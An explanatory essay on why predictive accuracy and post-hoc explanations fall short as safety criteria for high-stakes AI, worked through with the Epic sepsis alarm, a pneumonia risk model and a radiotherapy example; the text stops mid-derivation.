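# The limits of predictive accuracy and post-hoc explanation as safety criteria for high-stakes AI

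## What accuracy and explanation measure, and what a safety criterion must do

Hospitals, carmakers, welfare offices and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can injure people, stop their income or destroy their data. Before an organisation deploys such a system, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, often from two kinds of evidence. One is predictive accuracy, which is how well the system's outputs match known outcomes on a set of test cases. The other is explanation, an account of why the system gave a particular output. How much this evidence shows about the harm a system may do depends on what each kind measures and on whether people can repair a wrong decision.

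### Accuracy, counted on 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital tests a model that estimates each patient's risk of internal bleeding after an operation. In this invented example, the test covers 1,000 patients, 60 of whom later bled, and the model gives each patient one of three scores.

| Risk score | Patients | Bled | Did not bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 15 | 735 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
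| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

If the hospital sounds an alarm at a score of 10% or more, it gets 250 alarms. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the alarm catches, is 45 of 60, or 75%. Specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom no alarm sounds, is 735 of 940, or about 78%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is 45 of 250, or 18%. A nurse answering an alarm needs the PPV, because she knows the alarm has sounded but not whether the patient will bleed. Sensitivity and specificity group patients by outcome, which nobody knows yet when the model makes its prediction, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. PPV depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 6 patients in 1,000 bleed, the same sensitivity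 and specificity would give a PPV of about 2%.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when a condition is rare. If the hospital sounds the alarm only when the predicted risk of a bleed is at least 50%, the model classifies 940 of 1,000 patients correctly. A model that never sounded an alarm would also classify 940 correctly, but it would miss every bleed.

The AUC (area under the curve) can be calculated without choosing an alarm level. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient who bled above a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table holds 60 × 940 = 56,400 such pairs. The patient who bled scores higher in 37,575 of them and the same in 15,250, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it would stay at 0.80 if the model divided all its scores by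 ten, but the highest score would then be 5% and the alarm would never sound.

The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how well stated risks match observed frequencies. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 200 patients with a score of 10% did bleed. Real models are often less well calibrated, and the consequences can be large. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two heart-disease models on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

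The alarm level cannot be set from these numbers alone, because choosing it means weighing one kind of harm against another. An alarm at 10% makes sense if the hospital will accept up to nine needless interventions for each needed one. Net benefit applies this ratio by subtracting one ninth of the false alarms from the true alarms. For the 1,000 patients, the model's net benefit is 45 − 205/9, or about 22, compared with about −44 for treating everyone and zero for treating no one. The 2024 guidance recommends reporting such a measure alongside AUC and calibration, and it rejects good statistical performance as sufficient grounds for using a model.

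### Five ways of producing an explanation

Some models, such as short lists of rules, are simple enough for people to read directly. For the rest, developers use either a separate method or the model itself to explain an output after the model has produced it. This is called a post-hoc explanation.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It runs the model on many altered copies of the case, made for instance by deleting words from a document at random. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the outputs, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism got 94% of its test cases right. LIME revealed, as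 the accuracy figure had not, that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each input a share of the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Suppose a model that uses only age and heart rate gives a bleeding patient a score of 50%, and its average score is 6%. Knowing only the age would move the expected score to 10%, and knowing only the heart rate would move it to 20%. If age comes first, it gets 4 points and heart rate gets 40. If heart rate comes first, it gets 14 and age gets 30. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets 17 points and heart rate 27, which add up to the 44-point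 difference. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so practical versions sample them and often assume that the inputs are independent.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount. For an image, the result is a map of the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. These methods can miss an important input where the model's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is entirely responsible for the output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The contributions then sum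 to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, but they depend on which baseline the user picks.

LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a changed case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) contains the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the smallest change in the inputs that produces the wanted output. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program measures distance. In the paper's test on a model of law students' grades, the search mostly changed the students' earlier grades under one measure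 and their exam scores under another. A counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, but it covers only some of what the decision depended on. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write their own explanations. Developers can ask a model to justify its answer afterward or to write out its steps before answering (called chain of thought). In both cases the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. This process doesn't measure the computation that produces the answer, so the explanation may or may not match that computation.

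An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a simpler stand-in for a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. Researchers dispute how much a partial account is worth. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that several popular explanation methods are uninformative about complex models without further assumptions.

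### What a safety criterion must do

A safety criterion is a test that a system must pass before use because people expect passing to limit the chance or size of harm. A test can be informative without doing this, so it helps to ask whether it provides a description, a likelihood or a bound on harm.

The SHAP values for the bleeding patient describe how the model produced its score. They do not show whether the patient will bleed or what the surgeon will do about it. An explanation can expose a defect, as one did with the newsgroup messages, and repairing that defect may well make the system safer. But the safety gain comes from the repair, and a sensible-looking explanation does not establish that the model has no defects.

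The table of 1,000 patients suggests that about a quarter of future bleeds will go without an alarm, but this estimate depends heavily on future patients resembling these. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can match on accuracy, calibration and coverage (how often a model's stated range contains the true answer) yet behave very differently in deployment. They conclude that a tester needs access to how the model reaches its decisions. The theorem shows that such pairs of models can exist, but not how often they occur in practice, which is an empirical question.

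A bound is a limit on the worst that can happen, and it holds even when the model is wrong. For example, an infusion pump may be physically unable to exceed a certain dose, and a storage system may keep every deleted file for thirty days. A bound does not improve the model, so the pump may still repeatedly give the wrong dose within its limit. It also covers only the harms its designers accounted for, and a dose that is harmless to most patients can hurt one with an allergy.

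A likelihood can still serve as a safety criterion if errors do little harm, or if they are rare enough for the number of decisions the system will make. How rare they need to be depends on whether they can be undone.

### Errors that average out and errors that end the process

Irreversible harm is harm that no later correction can undo. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) puts deaths and some injuries in this class, and treats most financial loss as recoverable through compensation, work or aid. Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that taking down a public message does not make its readers forget it, and warns that an action can do serious harm even if compensation is possible later. Irreversible harm has become a more pressing concern as companies let language models run commands and send payments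 as well as answer questions. A reader can spot and discard a chatbot's mistake, but the same mistake by a system with access to tools can change something permanently and, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, leave people fewer ways to correct it.

The arithmetic differs in the two situations. Suppose a program files invoices with 99.9% accuracy and each mistake costs £200 to fix. The expected cost is £200 per 1,000 invoices, or 20p an invoice, and the average cost gets closer to 20p the longer the program runs. The company can decide whether to use the program by comparing this cost with what the program saves, because savings on later invoices can offset the cost of earlier mistakes.

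Now give a program the same error rate, but let any one error wipe out the company's only copy of its records. There is no average to settle down to, because the first error ends the process. The company has to get through every decision, so the chances multiply. If each decision is safe with probability *s*, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them is *s* to the power *n*:

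| Safe per decision | Chance of no error in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 37% |
| 99.99% | about 90% |
| 99.999% | about 99% |

A success rate that looks excellent on a test report thus gives a system less than an even chance of making 1,000 decisions without an error, and each further step in reliability requires errors to become ten times rarer. Evidence for such rates is hard to get. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a study of the structured arguments developers use to justify that a system is safe, finds that going from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

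However, errors are seldom independent, especially when many copies of one model face similar cases. If a single hidden flaw caused all the errors, the company would have a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of a thousand at once. That is better than independent errors if one error is enough to end the process, but much worse if the harms accumulate. It also matters whose process is at stake. Each death is final, but a hospital that treats thousands of patients can reasonably compare the deaths under one alarm policy with the deaths under another, as net benefit does. For a single patient who goes through hundreds of risky decisions, the chances of surviving each one multiply.

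Some critics think the usual way of building AI systems neglects this difference. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that a system designed to maximise expected value will take irreversible steps too early, because it ignores the options those steps remove. The fault lies more in what designers include in the calculation than in expected value itself, which can account for lost options. But designers rarely know how to value those options, and a system that learns by trial and error cannot learn from a mistake that prevents further trials.

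These distinctions lead to three views of what to demand, which the cases in the next sections test. The first is to trust validated performance. Afroogh and colleagues would have qualified experts check predictions against real outcomes under agreed protocols, and would let people rely on a consistent record without claiming to understand how the model works internally. The second is to require explanation, because a good score can conceal a bad reason; its supporters can cite the 94% classifier and the theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues. The third is to limit the action itself. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that nobody can realistically design an open-ended system to be correct everywhere, so designers should identify materially irreversible actions and set boundaries there. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) extends this idea by requiring more evidence and independent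 review before an action goes ahead the less repairable it is.

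## A hospital sepsis alarm whose accuracy depends on how it is counted

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, supplies the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff before they would notice the condition themselves. Every 15 minutes, the model uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold that each hospital sets, an alert prompts a doctor or nurse to check the patient.

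A missed case can end in death, while a false alarm usually takes up staff time and sometimes leads to unneeded antibiotics. Researchers have measured the model's accuracy at many hospitals and found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.92. Some of that range reflects real differences between versions of the model and between hospitals, but some comes from how the researchers counted.

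### Version 1 and why Epic replaced it

Epic released the first version in 2018. Aquino reported in CAP Today that the company based it on 350 data elements from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which adds up inputs such as age, laboratory results and medications using fixed weights.

The model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by picking up the doctor's suspicion. In a test described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report the drop in AUC, from 0.62 to 0.47, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model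 Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

In a 2021 evaluation at the university's own hospitals, the model had already performed poorly, with an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it caught a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold low, which would produce more false alarms, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reported. Raising the threshold does cut false alarms, but researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence found that it also led to more missed cases and later detection. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might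 otherwise have missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Those patients made up 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis in the study.

Six was in any case the threshold Epic recommended, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested version 1 in two emergency departments in Houston. Alerts appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. In 550 of those visits the patient developed sepsis within six hours of the alert, which gives a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4% for the same alerts. The longer window also counts late alerts as correct, and in half of the 2,253 visits the alert appeared after sepsis had begun.

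Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, in November 2022. The model adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. It uses diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. The score still isn't a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

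### Four health systems, four thresholds

Wong and colleagues collected live scores from version 2 at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. Of the 227,091 hospital encounters, which included emergency visits, 3.3% met the definition of sepsis. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | PPV at that threshold | Sepsis cases excluded |
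|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Version 1's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The new model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In a separate test at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they counted only scores from before cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89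 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

A good AUC doesn't show how well a given threshold will work at a particular hospital, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a larger share of Oregon's alarms were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

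The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there drops from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group, with an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and harder to tell apart.

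All of these figures also depend on what counts as sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires worsening organ function together with an order for a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised and treated therefore counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. Conversely, an alert may count as correct only because it led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. This second problem was probably small in Wong and colleagues' study, since recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from staff, and they compared three official definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for national surveillance. PPV was highest under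 Sepsis-3, which classified more than twice as many patients as septic than the quality-reporting definition did.

### Why one set of scores gave three AUCs

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. They analysed 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of them with sepsis, and used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted per patient and 0.62 per prediction. It was 0.53 when they assumed that each alert would mute further alerts for eight hours.

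Counting per patient gives each stay one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Counting per prediction checks every patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each check compares the highest score of the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

An invented patient makes the difference clear. Her score passes 25 briefly 4.5 hours after admission and again from 10.5 to 11.5 hours, and she develops sepsis at 15.5 hours. Per patient, the model succeeds, because the second rise falls within the last eight hours before onset. The hourly checks give a much less flattering record:

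| Hours after admission | Score in past two hours | Sepsis in next eight hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Below 25 | No | Correct |
| 5, 6 | 25 or more | No | False alarm |
| 7 | Below 25 | No | Correct |
| 8, 9, 10 | Below 25 | Yes | Missed |
| 11, 12, 13 | 25 or more | Yes | Correct |
| 14, 15 | Below 25 | Yes | Missed |

With muting, the first alert silences the system until 12.5 hours, so staff get no alert for the second rise. The hourly count treats the only alert they do receive as false. Tuttle and colleagues think this explains much of the fall to 0.53, because patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay.

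The per-patient count overstates the model's accuracy in several ways. It selects scores by looking back from the onset of sepsis, which nobody at the bedside can do. It ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. It also gives patients without sepsis less time to trigger a false alarm. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, enough for about 19 scores, whereas an eight-hour window holds 32. Including these short stays probably also makes the ranking easier, since patients who go home after a few hours are usually less ill than those who stay. The hourly count compares only patients who are still in hospital.

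Even so, the per-patient count suits some uses. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, it matters little whether sepsis begins in three hours or thirteen. The hourly count also depends on the window chosen. With a twelve-hour window, the first alert in the example would have counted as correct. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method is right for every purpose and recommend reporting both.

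The gap at Tufts may be unusually wide. Dutta and colleagues, who had trained the model on their own patients, got an AUC of 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction with the same eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues got AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per patient and 0.75 to 0.86 for predictions four hours ahead. Tufts used the untuned version, which would probably have done better after local training, and its preprint has not been peer reviewed. Counting per prediction lowered the AUC in all three studies, but the size of the drop at Tufts should not be applied to a hospital that has tuned the model.

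### The alarms from 1,000 hospitalizations

At Tufts the model's sensitivity per patient was 62% and its specificity 87.6%. Applied to 1,000 hospitalizations with sepsis in 3.3% of them, those figures give:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alarm | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Staff would answer 140 alarms to find 20 cases, or six false alarms for each correct one. When each prediction was counted separately, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The alarm came a median of two hours before onset in the cases the model caught, and less than 45 minutes before in a quarter of them.

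Of the 860 patients without an alarm, 98.5% did not develop sepsis. This is less reassuring than it looks, because 96.7% of all the patients did not develop it either. The absence of an alarm lowers a patient's risk from 3.3% to about 1.5%. The model's failure to flag the 13 patients who did develop sepsis causes no harm if doctors keep looking for it as they did before. But if they come to treat the absence of an alarm as an all-clear, they may start treatment later than they would have without the model, and no accuracy figure limits how often that happens.

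Too many false alarms create a risk because people stop responding to them. Wong and colleagues calculated that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In their simulation, muting alerts for eight hours removed many of them but left the PPV low. They still recommend muting, along with checks by bedside nurses or short team meetings to sort real cases from false ones. The Tufts result suggests that muting can hide the alerts that matter most, so a hospital would need to test its muting rule as well as the model.

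### Whether patients fared better

Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues measured whether patients did better with the model than without it, which takes an outcome trial or something close to one. Reviews of sepsis alerts disagree on whether they reduce deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) concluded that recent studies do not support the claim that such tools reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays for adults. A few studies have looked at the Epic model itself.

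The best of them is a randomized trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the tool as the Epic Sepsis Model, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, gives the results for 598 patients with sepsis. Those in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Over 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial appeared in early 2022, before version 2 existed, so these patients benefited from the version that had done so poorly elsewhere. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial and later worked on the four-system study, argued in a statement from Case Western Reserve University that testing a score in isolation does not reflect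 how hospitals would use it. The trial supports his argument, since a mediocre predictor can help if it sets off a fast response. However, the alert also went automatically to a pharmacist, and the trial cannot separate the pharmacist's contribution from the model's. The reported figures cover only patients with sepsis, so they leave out any harm that false alarms did to patients without it.

Cull, Brevetta and Gerac (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared one hospital before and after it introduced the alert. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 24.3% to 15.9%, a result they call hypothesis-generating. Dutta and colleagues point out that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which alone can produce such a fall. If 24 of 100 septic patients die, recording another 50 mild cases who all survive lowers the death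 rate to 16% without preventing any deaths.

A more recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, avoids that problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It used data from before the launch to estimate that 1.82% of patients would have died without the alert. The observed rate was 1.21%, and antibiotic use was also lower than expected. But the study covered one health system, did not randomize patients and had only four months of data with the alert switched on. The drop in deaths is also suspiciously large. Patients with sepsis accounted for about 46% of hospital deaths at Wong and colleagues' four sites. If the same was true here, an alert that helped only those patients would have had to prevent about 70% of their deaths to cut total deaths by a third, so something else at the hospitals had probably changed as well.

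## Two medical risk models whose correct predictions could harm patients

Much of the argument over the sepsis alarm was about how to count its errors, but even an agreed count would not show how decisions based on the alarm affect patients. Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcome that the score predicts. A model can therefore predict correctly and still lead doctors to the wrong decision, as a pneumonia model from the 1990s could have done. A hypothetical model for rationing radiotherapy has a worse problem, because its measured accuracy would rise as more patients died.

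### Why asthma looked like good news

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay. The team hoped to test a model in a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the most accurate model never reached one.

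That model was a neural network, which combines its inputs through many weighted sums that are hard to interpret. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset its AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

A less accurate candidate produced readable if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The team's doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive treatment together worked so well that asthmatics died less often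 than other pneumonia patients.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of asthmatics die when hospitals treat them intensively, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A model that gives asthmatics a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records. It also passes a test on new patients, as long as doctors keep treating asthmatics the same way. But if the hospital starts admitting only patients with a score above 8%, it sends the asthmatics home, where they die at four times the predicted rate.

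Whether the 5% is right therefore depends on what people use it for. As Caruana points out, an insurance company estimating future costs should use the lower figure, because asthmatics will keep receiving intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without that care.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too, since it was trained on similar records. They could have fixed that one problem, perhaps by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they worried that they had no way of finding the others. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, the network might rate pregnancy as protective, and the hospital would send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model also contained the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could change to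 zero or a positive number.

### Reading the model and repairing it

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a newer kind of readable model. For each of 46 inputs, such as age or temperature, it has a graph that assigns points to every possible value. Ten more terms cover pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model adds a patient's points to a baseline and converts the total into a probability of death. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises that to about 23%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a point.

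The model has only 56 terms, so a doctor can look through all of it. On 4,352 test patients it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than two less readable methods, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843.

The graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk. They showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the rules of the 1990s had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, and recommend investigating before changing anything. The graphs also exposed oddities in the records, such as a heart rate recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because the database stored every rate between 40 and 120 as "normal".

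An expert can repair the asthma graph by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. Deleting it does not change the average prediction, because each graph averages zero across the training patients. To redraw it, the expert has to estimate from medical knowledge how many points asthma should add, because the records include few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

Correcting the model would also slightly lower its test accuracy. The test patients include the same well-treated asthmatics, so in the invented example a corrected score of 20% would be four times too high for them. A hospital that chose between the two versions on test accuracy alone would pick the dangerous, uncorrected version.

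According to Caruana, removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem either, probably because other inputs carry some of the same information. Wheezing was also one of the 46 inputs, so a model trained without asthma could somewhat underestimate the risk for patients who wheeze, and an expert might not think to check for the error there. Caruana would instead keep such variables and edit the trained model.

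### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

A strange rule revealed the problem in the pneumonia case, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the model contains nothing strange.

A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers use the centre's old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model correctly gives these patients a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre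 is now withholding it from patients who would have benefited and giving it to patients who gain nothing.

To work out when this can happen, van Amsterdam and colleagues use a simple setting with one treatment that patients either get or don't, one yes-or-no outcome, and one yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast tumour growth. Doctors treat a patient if the predicted probability of the outcome is above a chosen threshold. A model is *harmful* to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under this policy than under the previous one. A model, together with its threshold, is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

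The main theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues applies when doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model arrived, treat only one of two groups once they use it, and see the same mix of patients throughout. Under these conditions, if doctors treat the group with the better outlook and the treatment makes neither group worse off, the model is always self-fulfilling. It is also harmful if the group that loses the treatment had been benefiting from it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the historical data, so a model with a high AUC in a validation study can still be harmful and self-fulfilling.

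Suppose the centre has 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone with radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive for six months, exactly as the model predicts. Without radiotherapy, six-month survival in the fast-growing group drops to 20%.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
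| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Alive at six months, everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Alive at six months, only slow-growing treated | 60 | 20 | 80 |

When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deaths with the lower score. With everyone treated, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, the shares are 60 of 80 (75%) and 80 of 120 (67%), so the AUC rises to 0.71, while overall survival falls from 50% to 40%.

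The AUC rises because withholding treatment from the group with the worse outlook widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes. The increase in this example is not extreme. In simulations with treatment effects that van Amsterdam and colleagues consider reasonable, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

The reverse also happens. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks and becomes harder to tell apart from everyone else. The AUC falls because patients are doing better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that poor results such as the one at Michigan for the sepsis alarm could partly have this cause. In their simple setting, what a change in AUC means depends on who gets the treatment and who got it before:

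| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high predicted risk | No one | Patients do worse | Patients do better |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Everyone | Patients do better | Patients do worse |
| Patients at low predicted risk | No one | Patients do better | Patients do worse |
| Patients at low predicted risk | Everyone | Patients do worse | Patients do better |

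The radiotherapy centre is in the last row. The pneumonia model comes closest to the second row, although doctors in the 1990s did not treat all patients alike. If hospitals had sent asthmatics home, more of these low-scoring patients would have died, and the AUC would have fallen. Monitoring the AUC would have revealed the problem, but only after the deaths. At the radiotherapy centre, the same monitoring would show an improvement.

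### Why stable calibration means the model changed nothing

The centre would do better to monitor calibration. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% now do, which is a clear warning if someone interprets it correctly. People commonly respond to drifting predictions by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would predict 20% for the fast group and be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71. But the recent records would include no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could tell from them what the untreated patients had lost by not being treated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the advice to monitor and update models for putting predictive accuracy first, and they found the same emphasis in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency.

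It might seem, then, that a model is safe if it is well calibrated before deployment and stays that way without updates. In the simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has not changed the outcome it predicts. If the model is calibrated on the old records, each group's score equals its survival rate under the old policy. If the model is still calibrated after deployment, the same score equals the group's survival rate under the new policy. The two rates must therefore be equal. With treatment counted as 1 and no treatment as 0, the difference between them is:

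change in survival = (new treatment − old treatment) × (survival if treated − survival if untreated)

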